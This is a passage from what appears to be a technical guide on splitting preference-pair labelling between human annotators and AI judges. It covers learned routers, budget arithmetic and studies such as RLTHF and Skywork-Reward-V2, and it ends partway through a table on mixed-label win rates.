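Suppose the router's only input is whether the prompt is about code, so it has one score for code pairs and another for chat pairs. If both scores start at zero, each correct label adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The person gave four correct labels and the judge gave three, so the total loss is 4.85.

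The loss is lowest when e^s equals the person's accuracy divided by the judge's. On code, the person was right three times and the judge once, so s = ln 3 = 1.10. On chat, the person was right once and the judge twice, so s = ln 0.5 = −0.69. The total loss falls to 4.16, and the router sends code to people and chat to the judge.

That leaves one wrong label, on pair 6, which both labellers got wrong. The judge alone makes three errors and the person alone makes two. A confidence cut-off with the same budget of three human labels would send pairs 4, 5 and 6 to the person and make four errors, because the judge is most confident on the programs it gets wrong. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since it has six pairs and one feature, and the router is scored on the pairs that trained it.

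The score shows which labeller is more likely to be right, but a developer with a fixed budget also has to rank the pairs, and the score can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the person is right on 90% of one kind of pair and the judge on 75%, while on another kind the figures are 60% and 48%. The score is higher for the second kind, because 60 ÷ 48 is 1.25 and 90 ÷ 75 is 1.20. But a human label removes more errors on the first kind, 0.15 per pair on average compared with 0.12 on the second.

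Training an ordinary regression model on the target column is safer. The average target for a group of pairs is that group's human advantage, which is two-thirds for code in the table and minus one-third for chat. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that the best fixed rule for a given sample is to rank items by machine loss minus human loss and defer from the top until the human budget runs out. The proof assumes that both losses are known, whereas a router has to predict them. If prices differ, the developer divides the predicted advantage by the price, as in the allocation rule.

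### The reference label

The target depends on which label counts as correct. The cheapest plan is to buy one human label per pair and use it as the reference. The human label then always counts as correct, so no target is −1 and the router learns only to predict the AI judge's errors. This is rejection learning, by an equivalence that Madras and colleagues prove.

The same problem arises less obviously when the panel includes the person being tested. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, and a developer takes the majority vote of five annotators as the reference. An annotator on the panel agrees with the majority 70% of the time, compared with 54% for an annotator outside it. A judge that picks the more popular answer 55% of the time agrees with the majority 52% of the time. Counting the annotator's own vote therefore increases the human advantage over the judge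 from 2 points to 18, which makes contested pairs look like hard ones.

Collecting four human labels per pair avoids this. One serves as the person's label and the other three form the panel. The developer can repeat the calculation using each annotator's label in turn as the person's label. At $1 a label, a doubly labelled pair then costs $4.

### How many doubly labelled pairs to buy

Each pair has only two possible labels, so when the person and the judge disagree, exactly one of them is right. All the nonzero targets come from these pairs. In the earlier project with 10,000 pairs, the two would disagree on about 20% of randomly chosen pairs if their errors were independent, so 200 pairs labelled by both would contain only about 39 disagreements.

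The number of pairs needed depends on the difference the router has to detect. In the same project, the human advantage is 15 points on hard pairs and 5 points on contested ones. Measuring that 10-point difference with a standard error of 5 points takes about 2,300 randomly drawn pairs, even if the developer already knows which group each pair belongs to. A router that has to learn the groups from the text needs more pairs.

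At $4 each, 2,300 pairs cost about $9,200, more than four times the $2,100 budget. A smaller training set isn't worth buying either. Suppose the developer buys 300 doubly labelled pairs for $1,200 and gets a perfect router. The panel labels remove about 45 errors and spending the remaining $800 removes another 120, for a final error of 13.35%. That is worse than the 13% from ranking by judge error, which needs no router training. With 100 times as many pairs to label and 100 times the budget, the same 2,300 training pairs would take about 4% of the budget, so learned routers are mainly worth considering for large projects.

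Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of human labels needed by training a model on 5,000 human-labelled images to predict when a person errs. They then used its predictions for 50,000 other images that had no human labels. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, against 95.1% for the confidence baseline. But it sent 48% of the images to people, compared with 21% for the baseline, so a developer who pays per label might prefer the baseline.

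DeSalvo and colleagues query a labeller only when the answer could change the router. Their method keeps a set of routers that still fit the data and picks one labeller at random for each training item. It queries that labeller with a probability that rises with the disagreement among the routers, and uses importance weighting to correct for the uneven sampling. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. However, it assumes that the correct answer to every training item is already known. For preference pairs, that answer is the panel's majority label, which is the most expensive part to collect.

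### Two routers that choose among machines

Routers are much cheaper to test when all the labellers are machines. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that judges more accurately but much more slowly. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained the reward model to compare two answers directly, using 6,766 human-labelled pairs.

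The router uses a measure of how far a new pair lies from the reward model's training data. The researchers keep this separate from how close the two answers are, because a close call may reflect real disagreement among people, which a stronger judge can't settle, while more knowledge should help with an unfamiliar pair. This is an easy way to approximate the distinction between contested and hard pairs. But the router isn't trained on DeepSeek-R1's record, so it relies on the assumption that the stronger judge does better wherever the reward model lacks data.

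The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark that deliberately exaggerates differences in style.

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs sent | Same number of random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
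| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending a quarter of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave two-thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. On that benchmark's ordinary chat pairs, the combination scored 98.3% when it sent 42.5% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1, compared with 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

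The effect on a trained model was small. Xu and colleagues used the combined labels in reinforcement learning and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. The win rate was 28.1% without DeepSeek-R1, 29.8% when the router sent it 18.3% of the comparisons, and 28.5% when it received a similar number at random. In another run, where DeepSeek-R1 judged a random 6.4% of comparisons, the win rate was 26.5%. Adding a better judge is unlikely to have caused that large a drop, so differences of one or two points may be partly noise.

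*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) comes closer to the doubly labelled design, with four small reward models in place of a person and an AI judge. Wu and Lu ran all four on 50,402 human-labelled pairs and recorded which ones matched the human label. They then trained a router on the pairs where one reward model was right and another was wrong, using the Bradley–Terry formula to score the reward models instead of the answers. They also trained another part of the network to predict whether each reward model would be right, so that the remaining pairs contributed too.

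The router reads the prompt and both answers. LASER, an earlier router by Nguyen and colleagues, used only the prompt. Wu and Lu argue that a reward model's decision also depends on the answers and the contrast between them. They combine the two answers' encodings by taking their sum and absolute difference, which stay the same if the answers are swapped. When people do some of the labelling, a prompt-only router lets a developer book annotators before generating any answers. But it can't detect a hidden fault in a neatly commented program.

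After this offline stage, the router keeps learning while the language model trains. It uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options whose quality is uncertain. For each reward model, the router keeps an estimate of quality and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a random value from each model's distribution and picks the reward model with the highest draw. Suppose one reward model has an estimated quality of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The router picks the second about 31% of the time. If further evidence narrows the second model's standard deviation to 0.02 but leaves its estimate unchanged, the router picks it only about 4% of the time, so the router explores less as it learns.

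With this combined router, the language model beat its starting version on 63.2% of AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 61.9% for the best single reward model and 58.4% for a random choice. Its accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, was 75.7%, compared with 74.5% for the best single reward model. Nobody knows in advance which single reward model will be best, so these comparisons understate the router's practical value.

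Most of the improvement appears to come from the offline stage. In a test on 2,939 pairs with known answers, the offline router picked a reward model that gave the right label 87.92% of the time. Adding Thompson sampling raised this to 88.23%, or about nine more pairs. This gain may be small partly because of the feedback signal. The router rewards a reward model when the language model's DPO loss on the resulting label is low, which happens when the language model already favours the answer labelled as better. The signal therefore measures agreement with the language model being trained as well as label quality.

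A router can predict whether a label is correct or how it will affect the final model. Correctness is easier to measure, but it doesn't reflect how much harm each wrong label does. Predicting the effect on the final model would account for that harm, but nobody can observe the effect of a single label, so developers have to use a substitute such as the training loss.

### When one labeller is a person

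Human labels arrive too late for the kind of online learning that Wu and Lu use. A reward model returns its result immediately, and the DeepSeek-R1 service that Xu and colleagues used could process 200 requests a minute. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a labelling system that combines language models with human annotators, sends selected items to a crowdsourcing platform and collects the labels whenever people finish them. A project with weekly deliveries over six weeks can update its router only five times before the last batch goes out. Routing to people therefore suits datasets that the developer builds before training starts.

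Wu and Lu's router looks only for the most reliable reward model, and they leave the trade-off between accuracy and cost to future work. That trade-off matters when a person is among the options, because every exploratory choice then costs a dollar or more. The price may also rise with difficulty. In the test by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 1.7 times as long on 719 uncertain pairs as on 719 random ones. If people also took 1.7 times as long and charged accordingly, $2,000 would buy about 1,180 labels instead of 2,000.

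A reward model also gives the same pair the same score every time, so one run is enough to record whether it was right. A human label depends on which annotator gave it. If 60% of annotators would choose A, a person recorded as right might have been recorded as wrong had a different annotator labelled the pair. The router needs more training pairs to average out this noise.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned router at the online retailer Wayfair for checking whether product photos meet 11 rules for a main image. The router sends each photo to a cheap model, the same model with extended reasoning, or a human reviewer. It learned from 6,550 photos with human verdicts to predict each model's chance of being right and the chance that both are wrong. If the chance that both are wrong is too high, or neither model looks reliable enough, the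 photo goes to a person. Otherwise, the router uses extended reasoning only when the predicted gain justifies the cost.

| Method | Accuracy | Photos sent to people | Reasoning cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning model only | 69.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned router without people | 69.5% | 0% | 56.4% |
| Cut-off on the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
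| Learned router with people | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

The learned router was not significantly more accurate than the confidence cut-off, and it sent slightly more photos to people. Its clear advantage was that it used less AI reasoning. Lyu and colleagues also count every human verdict as correct, which inflates the accuracy figures. On that assumption, having people review a random 21.7% of the photos would raise accuracy from 69.5% to about 76%. Choosing the photos carefully adds only about 7 more points, roughly half the total gain. If reviewers were wrong on 10% of the photos they received, the learned router's accuracy would be 80.6%.

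This router treats human verdicts as always correct, as HyPAC does, so it learns where the AI judges fail, not where people do better. *ACT as Human* (2025) does something similar without training a router. One model labels the data, another estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people check the most likely errors until the budget runs out. This is cheaper to set up, but like any ranking by judge error, it doesn't show where people would do better. It also depends on the second model not sharing the first one's mistakes.

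### A router trained on one dataset

A router can learn patterns from its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Wu and Lu tested their offline router on unseen pairs from HelpSteer3, which supplied some of its training data, and on RewardBench 2, which came from a different source. They removed pairs on which all four reward models were wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 |
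|---|---|---|
| Random reward model | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Best single reward model | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Majority of all four | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Learned router | 90.3% | 87.9% |

On familiar data, the router beat the best single reward model by 9 points. On new data, it led by 0.3 points, or about eight of the 2,939 pairs. On prompts that asked for precise instruction-following, it scored 65.6%, below the best single reward model's 70.9%. An encoder almost four times as large barely helped (88.1% overall), so the training data seem to be the main limit.

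A router that chooses between a person and a judge would probably face the same problem. Suppose its doubly labelled pairs include many programming questions from one website, on which the judge is weak. The router may learn to recognise the website's style and send its easy questions to people, while leaving hard programming questions from elsewhere to the judge. The developer should therefore draw these pairs at random from the pool awaiting labels, as with a calibration set, and also test the router on a source it has not seen.

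### Pairs that never reach a person

Once a router is in use, its decisions determine which new labels it can learn from. If it sends all questions about medicines to the AI judge, it gets no human labels on them, and an early mistake about that group can last indefinitely. Wu and Lu saw a similar problem in LASER's selection method, which often settled on one reward model after a few batches and stopped trying the others.

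Retraining on the pairs that people labelled can make this worse. Lyu and colleagues plan to retrain their router on the photos it sends to reviewers, which they describe as an informative sample rather than a random one. These photos are the ambiguous cases and the ones on which the models seem unreliable, so they provide no evidence about confident mistakes. Weighting can correct an uneven sample only if every item had some chance of reaching a person, and a fixed cut-off never sends confident items to people.

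The simplest remedy is to add an audit sample to the training data. If the router sends 8,000 pairs to the judge and the audit covers 2% of them, the developer pays for 160 extra human labels. Importance weighting then counts each audited pair 50 times in retraining, so a few unusual pairs can have a large effect on the router. The developer may need to pool several batches before acting on the results.

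Thompson sampling uses exploratory labels more efficiently because it concentrates them on groups where it is still uncertain whether people or the AI judge label better. But updating the router requires knowing which of them was right on each pair, and a single human label shows only whether the two agree. Finding out which was right takes a panel, so each fully informative exploratory pair costs about $4.

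The benefit of exploration also comes only in later batches. In a six-week project, evidence from the first week can improve routing in the other five, but by the last week there are no later batches to improve. A developer who plans to retrain the router should therefore do most of the exploring early.

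## Relabelling in rounds with a reward model

Relabelling in rounds needs no human labels to start, whereas a learned router needs thousands of pairs labelled by both people and the AI judge before it can route any. The judge labels every pair, a reward model trains on those labels, and people check the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the judge's label. A new reward model then trains on the corrected labels and picks the next pairs to check.

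### The reward margin

The conflict shows up in the reward margin, which is the score of the answer labelled as better minus the score of the other answer:

margin = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Reversing a label changes the sign of its margin. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 2 means the reward model gives the label an 88% chance of being right, a margin of 0 means 50%, and a margin of −2 means 12%.

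A pair can have a negative margin even though the reward model trained on its label. For example, if the judge preferred the out-of-office message with the dates in 95 of 100 similar pairs and the friendly one in the other five, the reward model learns that dates matter and gives those five labels negative margins. This works only if training stops before the model memorises individual labels, because after that every pair has a positive margin.

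The margin can reveal errors that the judge's confidence does not. The judge labels each pair separately, so it may be as confident about the five odd pairs as about the other 95. The reward model's scores reflect the labels on all the similar pairs.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the margin and other features of a pair to estimate the probability that its label is reversed. Earlier methods assumed either a single error rate for the whole dataset or only a few wrong labels. A router could use this estimate as the judge error in the allocation rule, but the rule would also require an estimate of how often people mislabel the same pairs.

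### One round of RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method developed at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A round goes as follows:

1. In the first round, an AI judge labels all the pairs, following a prompt with a task description, the criteria for a good answer and optional examples.
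2. A reward model trains on the labels.
3. A program computes every pair's margin and sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest.
4. The program reverses the labels with the most negative margins, and people label the pairs just above them.
5. The human labels and the most reliable AI labels become the training set for the next round.

The margins, plotted from largest to smallest, form a falling curve, and the program finds two points where the slope changes sharply. The elbow is near the top, and the pairs above it have large margins and mostly correct labels. The knee is lower down, and the pairs below it have the least reliable labels. The reflection point is where the margin equals minus the margin at the elbow, so if the elbow is at 2.0, the reflection point is at −2.0.

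Below the reflection point, the reward model's scores contradict the label as strongly as they support labels above the elbow. The method treats these labels as clear mistakes and reverses them without further annotation. Human labelling starts at the reflection point, where labels are still poor but the right answer is less obvious.

The table shows a made-up list of 1,000 pairs.

| Position in the list | Margin | Treatment |
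|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 6.0 to 2.0 (elbow) | Keep the AI label |
| 301–800 | 2.0 to 0.3 (knee) | Keep the AI label, but leave many of these pairs out of the next training set |
| 801–920 | 0.3 to −0.9 | Wait for a later round |
| 921–960 | −0.9 to −2.0 (reflection point) | Buy 40 human labels |
| 961–1,000 | −2.0 to −5.0 | Reverse the label automatically |

Two settings control the next training set. The back-off ratio determines how many of the AI-labelled pairs above the knee to leave out, starting with those nearest the knee. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears. If a back-off ratio of 60% means leaving out 60% of the 800 pairs above the knee, the top 320 remain. With an amplification ratio of 4, the 40 human-labelled pairs fill 160 rows, a third of the training set. Without either setting, they would fill only 40 of 840 rows and have little influence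 on training.

RLTHF leaves pairs in the middle of the list to the AI judge. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues reason that the judge's labels for these pairs are probably right slightly more than half the time, so human labels would be inefficient. Under the allocation rule, human labels are inefficient for contested pairs but not for hard ones, and a margin near zero does not show which kind a pair is.

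RLTHF also saves human labels by sharding, which means running all the rounds on a random part of the dataset. The final reward model then labels the whole dataset. By default, the shard is a quarter of the pairs, and humans label 4% of that quarter in each round, or 1% of the full dataset. The headline figures of 6% and 7% human labels therefore correspond to six and seven rounds.

Before the first round, people check a sample from the top of the list, less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with the AI labels there, the developer rewrites the judge's prompt before continuing.

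### Accuracy against a reference made by a reward model

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 161,000 pairs of assistant replies, and on about 93,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries. They used GPT-4o as the AI judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the reward model. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference labels on test pairs.

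| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| New reward model trained on the whole relabelled dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

Nearly 90% is surprisingly high for HH-RLHF, since the best AI judge in tests by Lee and colleagues agreed with people on only about 70% of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The appendix to *RLTHF* explains much of the difference. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label to which the model gave a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the ground truth in all the experiments.

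After this step, every reference label matches the ranking of one reward model. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well another reward model can reproduce that ranking, which is easier than predicting what people chose. If the test labels were changed at the same rate, 89.6% agreement with the new labels would mean between 65% and 85% agreement with the original ones. If the remaining errors were equally common among changed and unchanged pairs, agreement with the original labels would be about 70%, and RLTHF's gain over GPT-4o would shrink from 14.9 points to 7.5.

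The procedure follows *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which found that the 20% of human-labelled pairs with the weakest preferences significantly hurt a reward model, and that reversing their labels improved its results on validation data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that public datasets contain many mistakes by overworked annotators, and that RLTHF would unfairly spread those mistakes because it buys labels where the mistakes cluster. They report that a model trained by DPO on the changed labels did better than one trained on the original labels. However, an AI judge made that comparison, and consistent labels are easier to learn from whether or not they are closer to what people want. Changing a quarter of the labels can also erase minority views on contested pairs.

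The experiments simulated human annotators by returning the reference label whenever the method requested a human label. Human error was therefore zero and the human advantage equalled judge error, which removes the difficulty that makes routing between people and AI judges hard. A real annotator who errs on 10% or 40% of the pairs near the reflection point would add wrong labels, and amplification would repeat each of them four times.

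### Win rates after training

The researchers also used DPO to train small language models (3 billion parameters) on each set of labels. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's answers to 4,000 test prompts with those of the same model before DPO. The table shows the win rates.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
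| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reward model's changes | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The claim that RLTHF beats full human labelling is based on win rates of 58.1% for RLTHF and 55.7% for full human labelling. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 2.4-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. Another training run could also give somewhat different results. Both sets of labels in this comparison largely come from reward models, since the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute RLTHF's lead to the cleaner data used to train its reward model.

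*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) made a similar comparison with human judges on a small scale. It used a probe to label HH-RLHF, and four annotators compared 250 pairs of answers from the resulting models. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of the time against one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, it did worse than the one trained on the originals. Human judges can therefore also prefer a model trained on machine labels to one trained on HH-RLHF's original human labels, but the result depends on the training method. RLTHF's win rates come only from DPO, which the 2026 study found to be the method most sensitive to wrong labels.

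### How much the targeting contributes

With 6% human labels, RLTHF gained 14.9 points of accuracy on HH-RLHF. This was 15.9 times the random baseline's gain, which must therefore have been only about one point. On TL;DR the ratio was 5.3. These ratios don't show how much of the gain came from choosing pairs by reward margin, because RLTHF also repeated the human labels and discarded doubtful AI labels, while the random baseline only mixed human labels into the AI labels.

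An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, shows how much this matters. The table gives accuracy after five rounds with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

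Without the two settings, five rounds of targeted human labels added about one point, roughly what random labels added in the other experiment. The large gain appeared only when the human labels substantially influenced the reward model. The back-off ratio probably matters more than amplification, because a version that kept the back-off and used each human label only once started slowly but later overtook the more heavily amplified versions. Random human labels were not tested with amplification and back-off, so it is unclear how much of the 15.9-fold advantage comes from choosing the right pairs.

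In the first row of human-free results, a reward model was repeatedly trained on the judge's labels, keeping only those it agreed with. This produced no improvement, so the gain in the full version depended on new information from outside this process.

Buying the labels in several rounds gave up to 4.2% more accuracy by the fourth round than buying them all at once. Rounds of 4% did not clearly beat rounds of 8%. The researchers recommend about two batches to reduce training and waiting time, which would suit a project with weekly deliveries. They also suggest starting with high back-off and amplification ratios and lowering them as human labels accumulate.

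The starting judge mattered little once 10% of the labels came from humans. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but the gap shrank to 0.4 points on HH-RLHF and disappeared on TL;DR.

The $2,100 project is probably too small for relabelling in rounds. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that running the rounds on an eighth of each dataset, about 20,000 pairs of HH-RLHF or 11,600 of TL;DR, could limit accuracy. The project has 10,000 pairs in total, so even without sharding, its reward model would train on fewer pairs than any in the experiment.

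### Eight rounds of Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also alternates between labelling and training, but it uses people to find where the reward model fails. It started with preference data from more than 40 public sources, most of it written and labelled by language models. Over eight rounds, people and AI judges checked and relabelled roughly a million of these pairs.

The reward model trains on the AI-labelled pairs, and the human-labelled pairs serve as its validation set. In each round, the researchers keep the version of the model that agrees most often with the human labels, then use its remaining mistakes to choose new pairs. A search program compares pairs by prompt and by tags such as task type, and retrieves the unchecked pairs most similar to the ones the model got wrong.

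The number retrieved depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

At p = 0.7, the reward model agrees with the person without much confidence. The formula gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which rounds up to 3 new pairs. At p = 0.95 it gives 0.4, which rounds up to 1. At p = 0.3 the reward model is wrong, and the program retrieves the maximum of 8.

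Suppose the reward model gets 20 of 100 human-labelled pairs wrong, 30 right with p = 0.7 and 50 right with p = 0.95. The program retrieves 160 new pairs near the mistakes, 90 near the uncertain cases and 50 near the confident ones, so more than half of the new pairs come from a fifth of the human labels.

AI judges then label the new pairs. For each one, a second search finds up to eight similar human-labelled pairs, which are added to the prompt as examples. Several language models each label the pair repeatedly, and the program combines their answers within each model and then across models.

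Fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for roughly nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The paper estimates the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, well below Lambert's figure of a dollar or more, though the researchers did some of the work unpaid. The annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide. This sped up the work but made contested pairs the least likely to get a careful human label.

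### The value of the human labels

The researchers tested how much people contributed by running several versions of one round and comparing the resulting reward models on a set of benchmarks. Letting AI judges filter the data alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model, and adding retrieved human examples to the judges' prompts raised it by another 0.9.

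How people worked mattered as much as whether they took part.

| Human labelling in one round | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Annotators also see the tags and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Annotators also use search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 74.2 |

The three groups of annotated pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain of 0.4 from plain human labelling could be noise. The human advantage in this project came largely from checking facts and running code, which takes longer than giving a quick opinion. Labels took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes each. For a developer with a budget, a quick opinion from a person without tools may not be worth much more than an AI label.

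A longer comparison covers all eight rounds. In one version, the AI judges and the reward model filtered the data without human labels or examples. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding those pairs back to the training set.

| Data after eight rounds | Rejected pairs removed | Rejected pairs reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges and reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
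| With human labels and guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The uncurated data gave a score of 72.2. Scores were 4.8 points higher with human guidance than without it when the rejected pairs were left out, and 8.5 points higher when they were reversed. Reversing labels added four points with human guidance but barely helped without it. This suggests that rejecting a label is useful evidence for the opposite label only when the rejection draws on human judgement, which is a reason to doubt fully automatic reversal. The gap may understate the benefit of human guidance, because the reward model in the version without it came from the human-guided pipeline.

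### Correcting labels and guiding the judge

A developer can use a human label to replace one wrong AI label, or show it to the judge to improve many AI labels. Under the allocation rule, a human label removes at most one error. RLTHF's human labels covered 6% of HH-RLHF and raised accuracy by 14.9 points, so each label removed about 2.5 errors if the test accuracy holds for the whole dataset. The reward model spreads each correction to similar pairs. The estimate of 2.5 depends on the model-made reference and on annotators who never err, so it is probably close to the best case.

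Guiding the judge pays off when a small improvement applies to many pairs. In the $2,100 project, 200 human labels on hard pairs cost $200 and remove 30 errors. Using 200 labels as examples for the judge would match that if they lowered its error rate by 0.3 points across all 10,000 pairs:

errors removed by guiding = number of AI labels × fall in judge error

With a million pairs, a fall of 0.003 points would be enough to break even. Longer prompts reduce the benefit. If adding eight examples to the prompt raised the price of a judgement from one cent to three, the judge's bill would rise by $200 and the break-even point would double to 0.6 points.

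Examples can lower the judge's agreement with people, as they did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* chose examples similar to the pair being judged. This method needs a large and varied collection of human labels. With 200 labels, many prompts would have no close match.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also tested its methods against its own human labels. AI judges alone agreed with them on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools reached 81% and 76%, and the combination of AI judges, human curation and retrieved examples reached 93% and 84%. Annotators had used AI tools to make the reference labels, which favours methods that include AI. Even so, a developer might get better labels by spending some of the money for quick human labels on human guidance for AI judges instead.

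Correction is better for rare or unusual errors, because an example about nested date ranges won't help the judge with a bug of another kind. Guidance is better for errors that follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers. A project can do both with the same labels, since a corrected pair can also serve as an example.

The paper offers a budget formula for a project that uses both:

cost = human price × human labels + guided price × AI labels + checking price × remaining pairs

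Its example assumes a budget of $50,000 and prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided AI label and $0.01 per cheap check. It suggests spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million cheap checks, but the guided labels alone would use up the second $25,000. That money could instead buy 200,000 guided labels for $10,000 and 1.5 million checks for $15,000. Human labels would then take half of the budget and cover about 3% of the pairs.

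### When the checker learns from the judge

Using a reward model trained on the AI judge's labels to find the judge's errors is circular. The reward model can identify labels that deviate from the judge's usual pattern, but it can't detect that the pattern itself is wrong.

Suppose a dataset has 900 everyday questions and 100 pairs of programs in which the neater program has a hidden fault. The judge gets 90 of the everyday questions wrong, with no pattern to its mistakes, and picks the faulty program in 80 of the 100 program pairs. The reward model learns the majority pattern in each group, so its predictions differ from every label that breaks that pattern.

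| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wrong AI labels | Labels the reward model rejects | Rejected labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 900 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Programs with a hidden fault | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Reversing all 110 rejected labels would remove 90 errors and add 20. The overall error rate would fall from 17% to 10%, but every label on the programs would then be wrong.

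If people checked the 110 rejected labels instead, they would correct the labels on the 90 everyday questions and confirm those on the 20 programs, leaving 80 errors. Amplification could then help by repeating the 20 confirmed labels four times, so that they weigh as much as the 80 wrong ones. The next reward model would no longer clearly favour neat comments, and the margins on the other programs would fall towards zero, so people might check some of them in a later round. But the reward model gives the lowest margins to labels that break a strong pattern, so the 20 correct labels could easily fall below the reflection point, where RLTHF reverses them before anyone sees them.

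Real judges make this kind of error. In the study by Li and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo preferred detailed answers to correct ones. The small check at the top of RLTHF's list would probably miss such a bias if it affected only a few kinds of question. On a quarter of HH-RLHF, a 0.1% check covers about 40 pairs, and a bias affecting 1% of the data would appear in that sample less than half the time.

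*Skywork-Reward-V2* partly avoids the problem by measuring the reward model's mistakes against human labels. If annotators had run even a few of the faulty programs, the reward model would fail on those pairs, and the search would retrieve others like them. The method still can't detect mistakes on kinds of pair that people have never labelled.

The project also compared reward models used to check labels. One, which the paper calls the gold reward model, was trained only on human-verified pairs. Another was trained on AI labels from judges with human guidance. People then looked at random pairs whose labels each model had kept or reversed.

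| Reward model used as a checker | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Trained on guided AI labels | 78% | 79% |
| Trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both of the last two | 86% | 92% |

The model trained on human-verified labels was the better checker, particularly when it reversed a label. Combining the two models gave a smaller further gain. A developer who plans to flip labels automatically should therefore train the checker on human labels if there are enough of them. Flipping labels with a weak checker is risky, since people disagreed with 40% of the older models' reversals.

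The human labels in this project were not fully independent of AI. Language models had pre-checked many objective pairs before annotators saw them, and the annotators could consult some of the same models that later served as judges. The annotators were responsible for the final decision, but a person who reads an AI verdict first may be less likely to notice its mistakes. Hiding the AI's verdict until the annotator has given a first answer would reduce this risk but slow the work.

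Another signal is disagreement between the reward model and the language model being trained. *Targeting Misalignment* treats answers on which the two conflict as areas where both models lack knowledge, and sends them to people. In its experiments on two tasks, this improved the trained model even when the original reward model was biased. The language model can serve as an independent check if it learned its preferences elsewhere. After enough training on the same reward model, it will tend to favor the same answers, and the conflicts that signal a problem will disappear.

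## Training and measuring with a mix of human and AI labels

After routing, a dataset has human labels on some pairs and AI labels on the rest. The router chose which pairs went to people, so the two groups differ. A developer who treats all the labels alike can get a misleading measurement and a reward model with the judge's bias.

### How routed labels distort a win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. The test has 10,000 pairs, and the router sends a random half of the programming pairs to people.

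| Kind of pair | Pairs | People prefer the new model | AI judge prefers the new model | Human labels |
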